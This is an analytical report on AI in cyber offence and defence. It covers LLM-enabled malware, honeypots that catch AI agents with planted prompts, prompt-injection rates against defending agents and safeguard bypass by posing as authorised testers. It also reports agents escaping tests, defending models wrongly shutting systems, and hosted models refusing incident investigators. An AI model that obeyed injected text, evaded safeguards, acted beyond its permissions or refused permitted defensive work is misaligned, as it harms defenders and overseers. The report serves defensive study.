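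PromptLock, a university prototype described in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), carries plain-language instructions instead of finished malicious code and has a model write the code during the attack. The security company ESET announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, then learned two days later that it was a research project (NYU Tandon, *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*). The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, without clearly labelling it as theirs. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, it did not work outside the laboratory.

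By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had analysed malware that contained an agent. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and receives the next tap or swipe to perform. It also places an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that pressing the button has no effect. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

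### What dependence on a model reveals

Malware that uses a commercial model usually has to carry an access key for the service and the prompts it sends. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro report in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* that they searched a year of VirusTotal files for such keys and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless, as Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* points out, because developers often leave keys in their programs by mistake.

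The search worked better when the researchers looked for the requests themselves and had a language model judge whether their purpose was malicious. This turned up MalTerminal, which used GPT-4 to generate ransomware code and may be the earliest malware of this type. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in an attack.

A provider that finds a stolen or abused key can cancel it, which cuts off every copy of the malware that relies on that key. This restores some of the antivirus firms' old advantage, since one discovery can again protect many victims. But attackers have already prepared for this. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new key without reinstalling it. PromptLock reportedly used a model that ran locally, without an outside provider, and QUIETVAULT used the victim's own AI tools, whose activity would look normal in an office of programmers.

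None of these clues helps much when the agent runs on the attacker's own computer and sends only commands to the victim's. The victim then can't see any calls to a model.

AI-written code can have recognisable quirks. Google found that LONGSTREAM, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, was padded with irrelevant code that checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. In CANFAIL, another example, comments explained which parts of the code did nothing. Attackers can remove such comments once they read about them, so the advantage to defenders will probably be short-lived.

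### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Hostile events are very rare compared with ordinary ones. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, such as logins and file openings, and 10 of them are hostile. A detector catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. That produces

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, the company needs about 208 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

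AI can do some of this first sorting, which security teams call triage. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI system on 794 cases based on patterns from real incidents. The system correctly rejected 73.4 percent of the false alarms, within the 70 to 80 percent range observed for human analysts. In the example, this would leave about 2,660 false alarms, still enough work for 55 people. Unlike a human team of normal size, the system can check every alarm, but at this accuracy it doesn't solve the problem by itself.

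Better scores can also mislead. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) cites research in which language models reached 94 percent precision, meaning that 94 percent of the alerts they judged to be real were real. If half the alerts in the test are real and the model catches all of them, it wrongly accepts about 6 percent of the false ones. At the same error rate, it would accept about 640 of the company's 10,000 false alarms along with the 10 real ones, and its precision would fall below 2 percent.

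AI triage could help more by connecting events. Suppose the 10 million events come from 20,000 accounts, each with 500 events a day. An innocent account then produces half a false alarm a day on average. If false alarms occur independently and the company investigates only accounts with at least five alarms, it will have three or four innocent accounts to check each day instead of 10,000 separate alarms. It will also investigate the intruder's account if all 10 hostile events come from it. Hugging Face noticed its intruder in a similar way, when its AI connected several warnings.

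In practice, false alarms are often related. A new backup program might set off hundreds at once, so the true number would be higher. An intruder can also spread its activity over many accounts, and the agents in Taiwan had 85. Ten hostile events spread over ten accounts would not reach the threshold of five on any of them. The defender would have to find another link between the events, such as the same unfamiliar machine connecting to each account. Language models may be well suited to this, since they can read different kinds of records together, but *SIR-Bench* covered only one type of cloud record and did not test whether an attacker could fool the system.

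### Decoys that identify AI visitors

A decoy computer, or honeypot, avoids most false alarms because employees have no reason to use it. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built honeypots for Palisade Research that could also detect whether a visitor was an AI. They gave the decoys web addresses that looked sensitive and placed messages on them asking language models to take a small extra action.

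Conventional attack software ignores such a message. A person can understand it but needs several seconds to read and type a reply, while the researchers' test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds. A visitor that quickly followed the message's instructions was therefore probably an agent.

In about three months, up to January 2025, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and 8 possible AI agents, or roughly one agent per million attacks. Some of those eight may have been people. One visitor followed the message but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, which suggested a human typing. The count could also have been too low, because an agent that ignored the message would have looked like ordinary attack software. The decoys were easy targets on the open internet, and a spy with a particular victim in mind would have had little reason to attack them. The result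 is good evidence that agents were rare in routine attacks at the time, but it is weak evidence about late 2026.

Later decoys are designed to delay the agent as well as identify it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes AgentSnare, which creates fake files and services during an attack based on what the agent has already done, and AgentTrap, which gives a series of consistent false replies. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes luring attackers into an isolated "shadow" of the system.

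Some research systems go further and break into the attacker's own machine through the agent. That could identify the attacker, but it would be risky for a company. Attackers sometimes run their agents on computers they have broken into, so the counterattack might hit another victim. It could also be illegal.

Attackers have begun to adapt to decoys too. *Say Shibboleth* cites work on agents that skip any machine they suspect of being a honeypot. Such agents make decoys less effective as alarms but may make them useful as a deterrent, because a cautious agent will sometimes mistake a real server for a decoy and leave it alone, and a defender could encourage that mistake.

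### Limited permissions and short-lived credentials

Defenders can also limit what an intruder gains from each success. If the account that prints invoices can open only invoices, an agent that steals it has to find another way to reach the personnel files. Any attempt to open them with that account will fail, and the failure is a useful warning because the invoice program doesn't normally open those files.

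A short-lived credential, such as a key that expires after an hour, hardly hinders an agent that uses it within a minute of stealing it. But the key will probably have expired by the time somebody sells it or finds it in a public file. Many of the exposed credentials that OpenAI's models used in July would presumably have been useless if they had expired within an hour.

There is little direct evidence of how much such measures slow a strong agent. GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy every time despite the network's standard defences, but nobody was watching for its failed attempts. Much of the value of strict permissions comes from someone noticing such failures and responding.

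### When to disconnect a machine automatically

People may be too slow to act. September's credential thieves built and launched their operation in six hours, according to CyberInsider, so a company whose security staff go home at night could miss an entire attack of this kind. Software can disconnect a suspicious machine in seconds, but it will sometimes disconnect the wrong one.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the alarm is right. If *q* is the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that disconnecting the machine would prevent, and *W* the cost of disconnecting it wrongly, automatic isolation pays on average when

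q × L > (1 − q) × W

With 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, *L* has to be at least 1,000 times *W*. If wrongly disconnecting a laptop costs $50 in lost work, the policy saves money only if responding to a real alarm prevents more than $50,000 of damage. For a hospital server whose shutdown costs $100,000, the threshold is $100 million. If the company can first filter its alarms so that there are only four false ones for every real one, the thresholds fall to $200 for the laptop and $400,000 for the server.

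It makes sense for defenders to automate the isolation of laptops well before that of servers, and to respond faster to a decoy's alarm than to an unusual login. A hospital may need to keep a suspect machine running if patients depend on it, while limiting which other systems it can reach.

### Agents that defend

A defending agent could investigate an alarm before acting on it. Barnes tested whether agents do this sensibly. In a simulated company, an attacker sent a deceptive email, used the stolen credentials, moved between machines and tried to take data. The defending agent could read records and emails, disconnect machines, block web addresses and reset accounts. Four models each defended the company in 40 scenarios.

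Whenever the models acted, they identified the threat correctly, but they often also shut down things that were not part of the attack. GPT-5.2 acted in all 40 scenarios, on average at the fourth of 15 steps, and made at least one wrongful intervention in 82.5 percent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and made at least one wrongful intervention in 45 percent of the scenarios, but it took no action to contain the attack in 15 of the 40. Across the four models, only 38 to 54 percent of interventions came after trustworthy evidence about the target.

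These models are about a year old, and 40 scenarios leave a wide margin of error. Newer models may well be more careful, but waiting for more evidence will still give the attacker more time.

Defending agents also have to read material that attackers wrote, including emails and malicious files. Xu and colleagues use the term "instruction boundary collapse" for an agent's failure to separate its instructions from the data it is working on. An attacker who causes this failure might get the agent to ignore an intrusion or disconnect a healthy server. In 2025, the FRUITSHELL malware already carried text intended to get past AI security tools.

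Barnes counted how often an agent took an action that used a name or address found only in hostile text. This happened in 0 to 7 percent of cases when the text crudely told the agent to ignore previous instructions, and in 15 to 25 percent when the text was written to fit the situation. An attacker who can send many emails may need only one to work. Defenders would be safer if the agent could only recommend disconnecting an important server, and either separate software checked the evidence or a person approved the action, though the response would be somewhat slower.

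Another approach is to try a defence on a copy of the network first. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes a change, such as a new firewall rule, a second writes the commands and a third criticises them. The system then repeats the original attack on the copy and checks that the network still functions. Of 1,782 attempts, 46.7 percent hindered the attack while keeping the network connected, compared with 10.7 percent for a single agent using the same model. Combining successful changes blocked about half of the attack's steps, and combining more than four brought no further improvement.

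COHORT used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, so a stronger one might do better. But COHORT's test of whether the network still functioned checked only that one machine could reach another and that a web page loaded, so a change that stopped the payroll system could pass. The attacker also followed a fixed script, whereas an agent would look for another route when a defence blocked it.

### A trial with both sides free to adapt

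In most tests so far, only one side can adapt. COHORT repeats a recorded attack, and Barnes's attacker moves through fixed stages. *SecRespond* (2026) gives defending agents a copy of a machine's disk after the attack is over. AISI's Zero Energy lets the attacker adapt but has no security team. An AISI test from the spring came closer to a two-sided contest by putting Mythos Preview up against active defenders. The model struggled, but much stronger models have appeared since.

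A better trial would let attackers and defenders respond to each other on several realistic networks, with simulated staff doing ordinary work. The organisers would randomly assign each network one of four defences: standard automatic controls alone, a human security team, a human team with AI triage, or defending agents allowed to disconnect machines. Expert human attackers should also take part, because a high success rate by agents alone might show only that the networks were weak.

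Some runs should contain no attack, and the defenders shouldn't know which. That would show how much damage the defenders do when nothing is wrong. The organisers would record whether the attacker reached its goal, how long the defenders took to notice, and how many hours of service the company lost. A defence that stopped every attack by disconnecting half the company would then score poorly because of the lost service.

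The trial would need about 42 runs with each of the two defences it compared to reliably detect a fall in the attackers' success rate from 60 to 30 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 a run on Zero Energy, and at that rate the attacks would cost about $14,000. Human defenders would cost far more, as would building enough different networks to show that the result didn't depend on one design.

The trial should also last for several rounds, with both sides studying the records of each round before the next. A new kind of decoy may work very well the first time, but there would be much better evidence that defenders could keep up if it still worked after the attackers had had a chance to adapt. The organisers would have to cut the networks off from the internet more securely than OpenAI did in July, since the attacking agents would again be running without safeguards.

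## Whether agents can disrupt power grids and water systems

Most of the attacks described so far targeted systems that hold information. To cut off electricity or water, an attacker has to affect operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. During the Taiwan campaign, agents scanned energy companies for a way in, but they were still far from causing a blackout.

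### Why a break-in doesn't stop the pumps

A small water utility might use office computers to send bills and store customers' details. At its pumping station, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller reads the water level in a tank, starts the pump when the level drops and stops it when the tank is nearly full. Staff can watch the level on a screen and change the settings. If an intruder takes over the billing computers, the utility may lose its customers' details, but the pump keeps running.

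It can be hard to get from a water utility's billing network to the one that controls its pumps. A well-designed utility separates the two and allows only a few closely monitored connections between them. An intruder who gets across will find equipment that few hackers have used, arranged differently at every plant. Stopping one pump may achieve little if a second starts automatically or the tank holds a day's water. To do serious harm, the intruder has to understand how the plant works, as well as its computers.

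Protective devices limit the harm further. A relay disconnects a power line when it detects a fault, and a relief valve opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. Some of these devices are computers that an intruder might reprogram, but a spring-loaded valve isn't connected to any network. Staff can also go to the station and work the pump by hand.

These barriers don't always keep the service running. In 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Fuel stopped flowing for about five days, although there was no sign that the criminals had reached the controls. Some small utilities also connect their controllers directly to the internet so that a contractor can adjust them remotely, which means an attacker can reach them without first getting through an office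 network.

### The Ukrainian outages

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. Staff restored power within one to six hours, largely by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand. The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months, and they needed a team of people to coordinate the final attack.

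A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption for a little over an hour. There is no firm count of the customers affected. This time malware sent the commands, but people had built it for the kind of equipment they expected to find. Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also hoped to cause lasting damage but failed because of their own mistakes.

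States are still doing this kind of preparation. Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026) reports Dragos's finding that one group spent 2025 mapping control loops across US infrastructure. A control loop is the chain that runs from a sensor through a controller to a pump or valve. Dragos says another group, which it also blames for the Kyiv outage, targeted small, scattered energy sites in Poland. If agents could do months of mapping in days, they would remove much of the work that has kept such attacks rare.

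### Drawing up a plan

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of how well AI models plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on 10 unnamed models. In 2,520 of these tests, a model received information about a possible target and had to produce a complete plan for reaching a stated goal.

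Three models succeeded in about 90 percent of their attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2 percent and the best American one 5.2 percent.

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, too many for luck to explain such large gaps. The models may differ in ability, though it is odd that an open-weight model beat three frontier ones. Safeguards could also explain the gaps, because a model that refuses to plan an attack scores as badly as one that can't. In that case, the low scores would be a poor measure of what those models could do for someone who got round the safeguards. Nobody outside Frenos can easily check this without the models' names.

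The study tested plans without carrying them out. A plan can look correct and still fail because a diagram is out of date or omits a backup at the plant. The models also started with information that a real attacker would have to collect. However, Frenos used a fairly simple agent framework, and co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one could have raised the scores. Frenos sells security to the organisations that such results would alarm, so an independent repeat with named models would be valuable.

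Sabin adds that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might disrupt a service. In an office network, an agent that guesses wrong usually gets an error message and tries again. At an old plant, a wrong guess might stop a controller, so an agent that is bad at causing one kind of damage could still cause another.

### Carrying out an attack in a laboratory

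*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by another company, the consulting firm Booz Allen, that went beyond planning. At its laboratory in Virginia, the firm built a mock factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, and cut it off from outside networks. It told the AI models which parts of the network they could work in but gave them no engineering documents or advice on industrial equipment.

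The models reached all eight goals that Booz Allen had set. In the last test, they found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. In one run, they got from the outer defences to the part of the network that controls machinery in just over 16 minutes. A model also identified a way to send commands to controllers while showing operators false readings, so staff could not be relied on to notice a fault on their screens.

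A model may need several attempts at each goal, so reaching all eight doesn't mean a 100 percent success rate. Booz Allen also required the models to wait for a person's approval before taking any action with a physical effect. Some defences worked for a time. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a setting on the equipment blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. Firewalls and other security tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, which a quick enough security team might have acted on.

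The result is much better evidence than a set of plans would be that agents can learn to use unfamiliar industrial equipment as they go. It is less convincing as evidence that they can cause power cuts, because moving a robotic arm requires only control of the arm, while causing a long blackout requires defeating backups and keeping engineers from restoring the supply. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since it sells security services, but its results fit those of the UK AI Security Institute. In the institute's tests, a version of Mythos Preview had sometimes completed the seven-step industrial attack in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

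### Which real attacks involved AI

The clearest official evidence is a US advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). It confirms that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. NSA (2026) announced the advisory on 19 August and listed energy, water treatment, chemicals and food among the targeted sectors.

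The agencies think the attackers were probably exploring these systems and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". In this case AI wrote code for people to use. The advisory doesn't describe an agent that picked its own targets or ran an operation.

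The agencies also say that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools. This is plausible, especially given the Booz Allen test, but they give no measurement of how much time the attackers saved.

A separate series of attacks did disrupt services. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, reports that a group linked to Iran had disrupted controllers in the government, water and energy sectors since at least March. Some victims lost money or had to interrupt their operations. In some cases the attackers' changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. The advisory does not mention AI when describing how the attackers got in and what they changed.

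Pogorelec writes that by October attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states within six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had shut down a British gas-turbine power plant for four days. The effects were limited. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, reports that some towns told residents to boil water as a precaution, and that the British shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply.

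There is no public evidence that AI-generated scripts caused the flooding or the loss of pressure in the water attacks. Sabin notes that the type of device in the August warning had played a key role in those attacks, but an attacker can use that type of device with or without AI.

| Case in 2026 | Reported physical effect | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers in the US | None | Wrote the scripts |
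| Intrusion at Mexican government organisations | None | Surveyed networks and singled out a water-management system |
| US water and wastewater attacks | Flooding and loss of pressure | None established |
| British power plant | Four-day shutdown | None established |
| Refrigeration controllers in French shops | Fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food | None established |

The two cases with clear evidence of AI use involved no reported physical damage. In the Mexican case, which Pogorelec also describes, the attacker mostly used Claude, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems. The attacks that caused damage have no established link to AI.

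The French case comes closest to joining the two groups. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that somebody changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops on 11 and 12 October. Food losses alone may have reached tens of millions of euros. France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Iranian Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps' cyber command.

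Researchers at the security company Recorded Future follow a group that is probably part of this unit. They found that it had begun running AI tools on its own systems, after using ordinary chatbot accounts, and that it was still targeting industrial controllers in late October. They have not connected the group's servers to the attack on the shops. The evidence doesn't show that the group used AI in that attack, though it would be reasonable to expect it to do so in future ones.

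### The argument about military agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that states will build fully autonomous agents for cyberwar and may lose control of them. They think this could happen long before anyone builds a superintelligent AI.

They argued that AI tools could already carry out every stage of a cyberattack with little or no help, except the last, in which the attacker decides how to use its access and acts. They called this stage the "weakest link" and knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent. They thought the remaining work was mostly to join the separate tools into one reliable system.

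Dubber and Lazar expect such agents to be built to attack electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services is a powerful way to coerce another country. A government might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders or cut them off. They call this a "cyber dead hand", after Cold War ideas about automatic nuclear retaliation. It might appeal especially to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Rivalry could push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly.

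The consequences of losing control of an agent would depend on what it needs to keep running. An armed drone that goes out of control eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar think a cyber agent could be much harder to stop because software can copy itself, spread across many computers and keep several ways of communicating. They think the result could be a catastrophe at least as severe as disasters like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

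The claim about feasibility has held up well. GPT-6.2 Astra has since crossed a complex network without help, and Booz Allen's models went on to operate machinery. The comparison with drones is less convincing. A cyber agent needs no fuel, but it needs computing power, and the agents that escaped their tests in July depended on their testers for it. But a military agent might have servers in several countries from the start, and its makers would have good reason to make it hard for an enemy to switch off, which might make it equally hard for them to switch off.

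The forecast also requires far worse damage than any seen so far. The Ukrainian outages lasted hours. An outage of several weeks could kill many people by stopping water pumps, heating and hospital equipment. To cause one, an agent would have to prevent repairs for weeks or destroy equipment that takes months to replace. Dubber and Lazar make a good case that states have reasons to build such weapons, but they don't show that the weapons could keep a country's power off for that long.

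### Expertise, redundancy and explosives

The usual reply, reflected in the title of Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), is that few attackers know how to damage an industrial plant. The article also reports that the security company Kaspersky is concerned about industrial firms giving public AI models their engineering problems to solve. Kaspersky expects someone to eventually use that accumulated knowledge against the firms. How far this happens will depend partly on whether AI companies train on those conversations.

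Much of the missing expertise is available elsewhere. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals. A model can read a manual in seconds. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that experts think powerful models are dramatically lowering the barrier to attacks, while also giving defenders new ways to protect specialised systems.

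Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get. An engineer may know things that no manual mentions, such as that one pump always runs during a heatwave or that an old valve doesn't close fully. Spies can steal plans and a model can help to interpret them, but the attackers who targeted Kyiv's grid in 2016 used specially built malware and still made mistakes. Lack of this knowledge is a bigger obstacle for criminals than for the states that worry Dubber and Lazar, because a state can employ its own power engineers.

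A grid's design also protects it. Operators keep spare generating capacity so that the failure of a large power station doesn't cause a general blackout. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) describes physical attacks on two German substations around the beginning of September. The second, near Cologne, disconnected five generating units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, but the wider supply remained stable. An agent that disconnected as much power through a computer network might also fail to cause a general blackout.

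Machine concludes that crude attacks can still do more damage than rogue agents, which seems right for now. But a saboteur has to travel to each substation and may get caught there, while the attack on French refrigerators affected more than 700 shops in two days. Refrigeration is much simpler than a power grid, though, and the shops used similar controllers, so somebody who understood one controller could affect many shops.

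Agents might be most useful for attacking many small utilities at once. Suppose they try to get into 5,000 small water utilities and disrupt only one in every hundred. If each utility serves 4,000 customers, 200,000 customers lose their normal service, nearly as many as lost power in Ukraine in 2015. No large utility is affected, but 50 towns would need help at the same time, perhaps from the same few contractors. The example leaves out the water already in each town's tanks, which could give staff time to recover.

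### Defences that a small utility can use

The simplest defence is to remove controllers from the internet. The agencies recommended this in both advisories, and it would stop attackers who search the internet for exposed devices. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warn that an owner may not know a controller is exposed if an outside contractor set up the connection, so the utility first has to list its equipment and find out who can reach it. If a contractor still needs remote access, the connection can go through a protected gateway that requires a second proof of identity.

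Changing default passwords is equally cheap. Booz Allen's models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' intended functions. New passwords would have blocked some of their routes, but many older controllers carry out any properly formed command, whoever sends it. Some controllers have a physical switch that prevents changes to their program while they run. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury advise owners of certain controllers to use it. An intruder can't turn the switch over the network, but an engineer may have to visit the site to make a legitimate change.

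Separating office networks from industrial ones gives defenders more time to respond. SANS, summarising Dragos's findings, says that intrusions in well-designed networks were "slower, louder, and easier to manage". The *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026*, which Palo Alto Networks produced with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, drew on data from more than 61,000 firewalls and found that threats appear well before intruders reach industrial equipment. This early warning helps only if someone acts on it, and an agent that crosses the boundary between the networks in 16 minutes leaves little time to do so.

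One badly placed connection can also undo much of the separation between networks. At Booz Allen, a single gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. A plant that only needs to send readings to its office can install a one-way gateway, which lets data out and physically blocks incoming commands. One-way gateways are less suitable where engineers have to make adjustments remotely.

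Manual operation is the last resort, and many organisations can't keep it up for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Forty-eight hours would have been long enough for the Ukrainian outages, but not for the four-day shutdown of the British plant. A utility may not employ enough staff to run its pumps by hand, and the people who used to do it may have retired.

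Staff also need to practise recovering from an attack. They need a trusted copy of the correct program, stored where an intruder can't change it, and they need to know how to reinstall it. They can't assume that a controller is safe because its pump runs normally. In one of the attacks linked to Iran, the altered program kept its normal functions but overrode instructions that maintained safe conditions. Forescout, another security company, advises organisations to rehearse their response to attacks that use AI. It also recommends using AI in defence but checking its output, which is sensible when a mistaken instruction could affect a town's water.

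Small utilities often lack the money and staff for even these measures. Under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Sabin's August article also describes cuts to federal cybersecurity resources and uncertainty over grants.

By October the White House, AI companies and security organisations had announced programmes to reduce utilities' costs and give them resources, including a foundation for US utilities launched by Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute. Free software would do little for a utility with nobody to install it, so the programmes would probably achieve most by paying for engineers to visit, remove exposed controllers and run a recovery drill. The number of utilities that completed such a visit would be a better measure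 of progress than the amount of money promised.

### What would change the assessment

On present evidence, AI can help attackers find and understand industrial equipment, and agents can probably disrupt some poorly protected sites. No public evidence shows that an agent has cut off a town's water or caused a blackout.

The first part of this assessment would be much stronger if investigators published records from a damaged plant showing that an agent chose and sent the harmful commands. AI-written code on an attacker's server wouldn't be enough, because a person might have run it, or it might never have been used. A second incident at a plant with different equipment would be especially important, because it would suggest that the agent could adapt to a new plant without months of human preparation.

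An experiment could test how much expertise in industrial systems still matters when attackers have AI agents. The organisers could recruit experienced hackers who had never worked with such systems and randomly give half of them a strong agent. Each person would try to interrupt service at a realistic but isolated copy of a water plant while engineers tried to keep it running. With 30 people in each group, the trial would probably detect an increase in the success rate from 10 to 45 percent. It should count an attack as successful only if customers would have lost service despite the tanks, backup pumps and manual controls.

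Longer tests would help assess the forecast of a catastrophe. The comparison with a tsunami would look badly overstated if agents repeatedly caused brief interruptions but engineers restored service within hours, and more reasonable if agents could stop several different plants at once and keep undoing repairs for days. The tests should include a run in which staff lose their screens and have to work by hand for more than 48 hours, since most organisations in the SANS survey could not say they were ready for that.

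## Whether limits on access to AI models hold attackers back

An attacker who wants to use one of the strongest models usually has to get past its developer's limits. If those limits work, they protect even small utilities that can do little to protect themselves. But attackers can download an open-weight model, and the limits sometimes stop defenders instead of attackers.

### From refusals to identity checks

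Developers can restrict a hosted model (one that customers use over the internet) by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering what goes in and out, and closing accounts. They may ask for proof of identity before unlocking the most sensitive abilities. They can also delay a model or give it to only a few organisations at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

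OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced hacking requests, such as getting round a login check or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with all its safeguards on and only 2.0 percent with the filters removed, which suggests that its training alone was enough to stop nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95 percent.

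An attacker would probably do better than 1.5 percent, because the test measured responses to a fixed set of requests and a real attacker can keep rewording them. Attackers have also got past safeguards by disguising their work as authorised security testing. The request alone often doesn't show whether it comes from a bank's own testers or a thief.

This is the main argument for checking who the customer is. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI began in April to focus less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets their most sensitive abilities.

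### Who gets a less restricted model

OpenAI calls its trusted access programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does much the same job and has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several models for defensive work, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra |
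| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the Astra models too, and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Help with responding to incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Help with authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Help with testing critical systems such as power grids and payment networks |

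An individual who applies to OpenAI needs a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. Anthropic asks individuals for government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and aims to answer within two days. It asks much more of organisations that want to write exploits, which must confirm that they do background checks and control the devices their staff use. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation also needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Even for approved users, Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier.

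An independent researcher can join only the lowest tier at either company. Anthropic's lowest tier includes the Mythos models, but OpenAI's keeps the normal safeguards on the two models that solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Many independent defenders therefore can't use OpenAI's best models for the work where those models would be most useful.

Some organisations may not qualify at all. Anthropic is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers whether someone could force them to hand over their access, which may count against applicants in some countries. It reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government.

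Small hospitals and utilities often rely on a security company, but neither Anthropic's programme nor OpenAI's automatically covers such a company's work for customers. Anthropic now approves some services in which the security company's staff use the model and the customer sees only the finished work. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers give the model their own instructions. OpenAI sends companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme.

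Defenders may also have to accept more monitoring. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. In late October OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared they would be training a competitor. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

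Checking customers' identities doesn't remove the danger from the model itself, because an approved customer could lose control of an agent, much as OpenAI did in July. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, to make it better at avoiding systems it has no permission to touch. OpenAI also released the model to only some Daybreak Red members at first.

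### When safeguards blocked the investigators

Hugging Face's staff had no such access in July. Hosted models blocked their analysis of the intrusion, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. Running GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

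Hugging Face pointed out that the attacker was "bound by no usage policy", while its own investigators had to work within one. It sent feedback to the providers and advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but it didn't treat the difference as an argument against safeguards.

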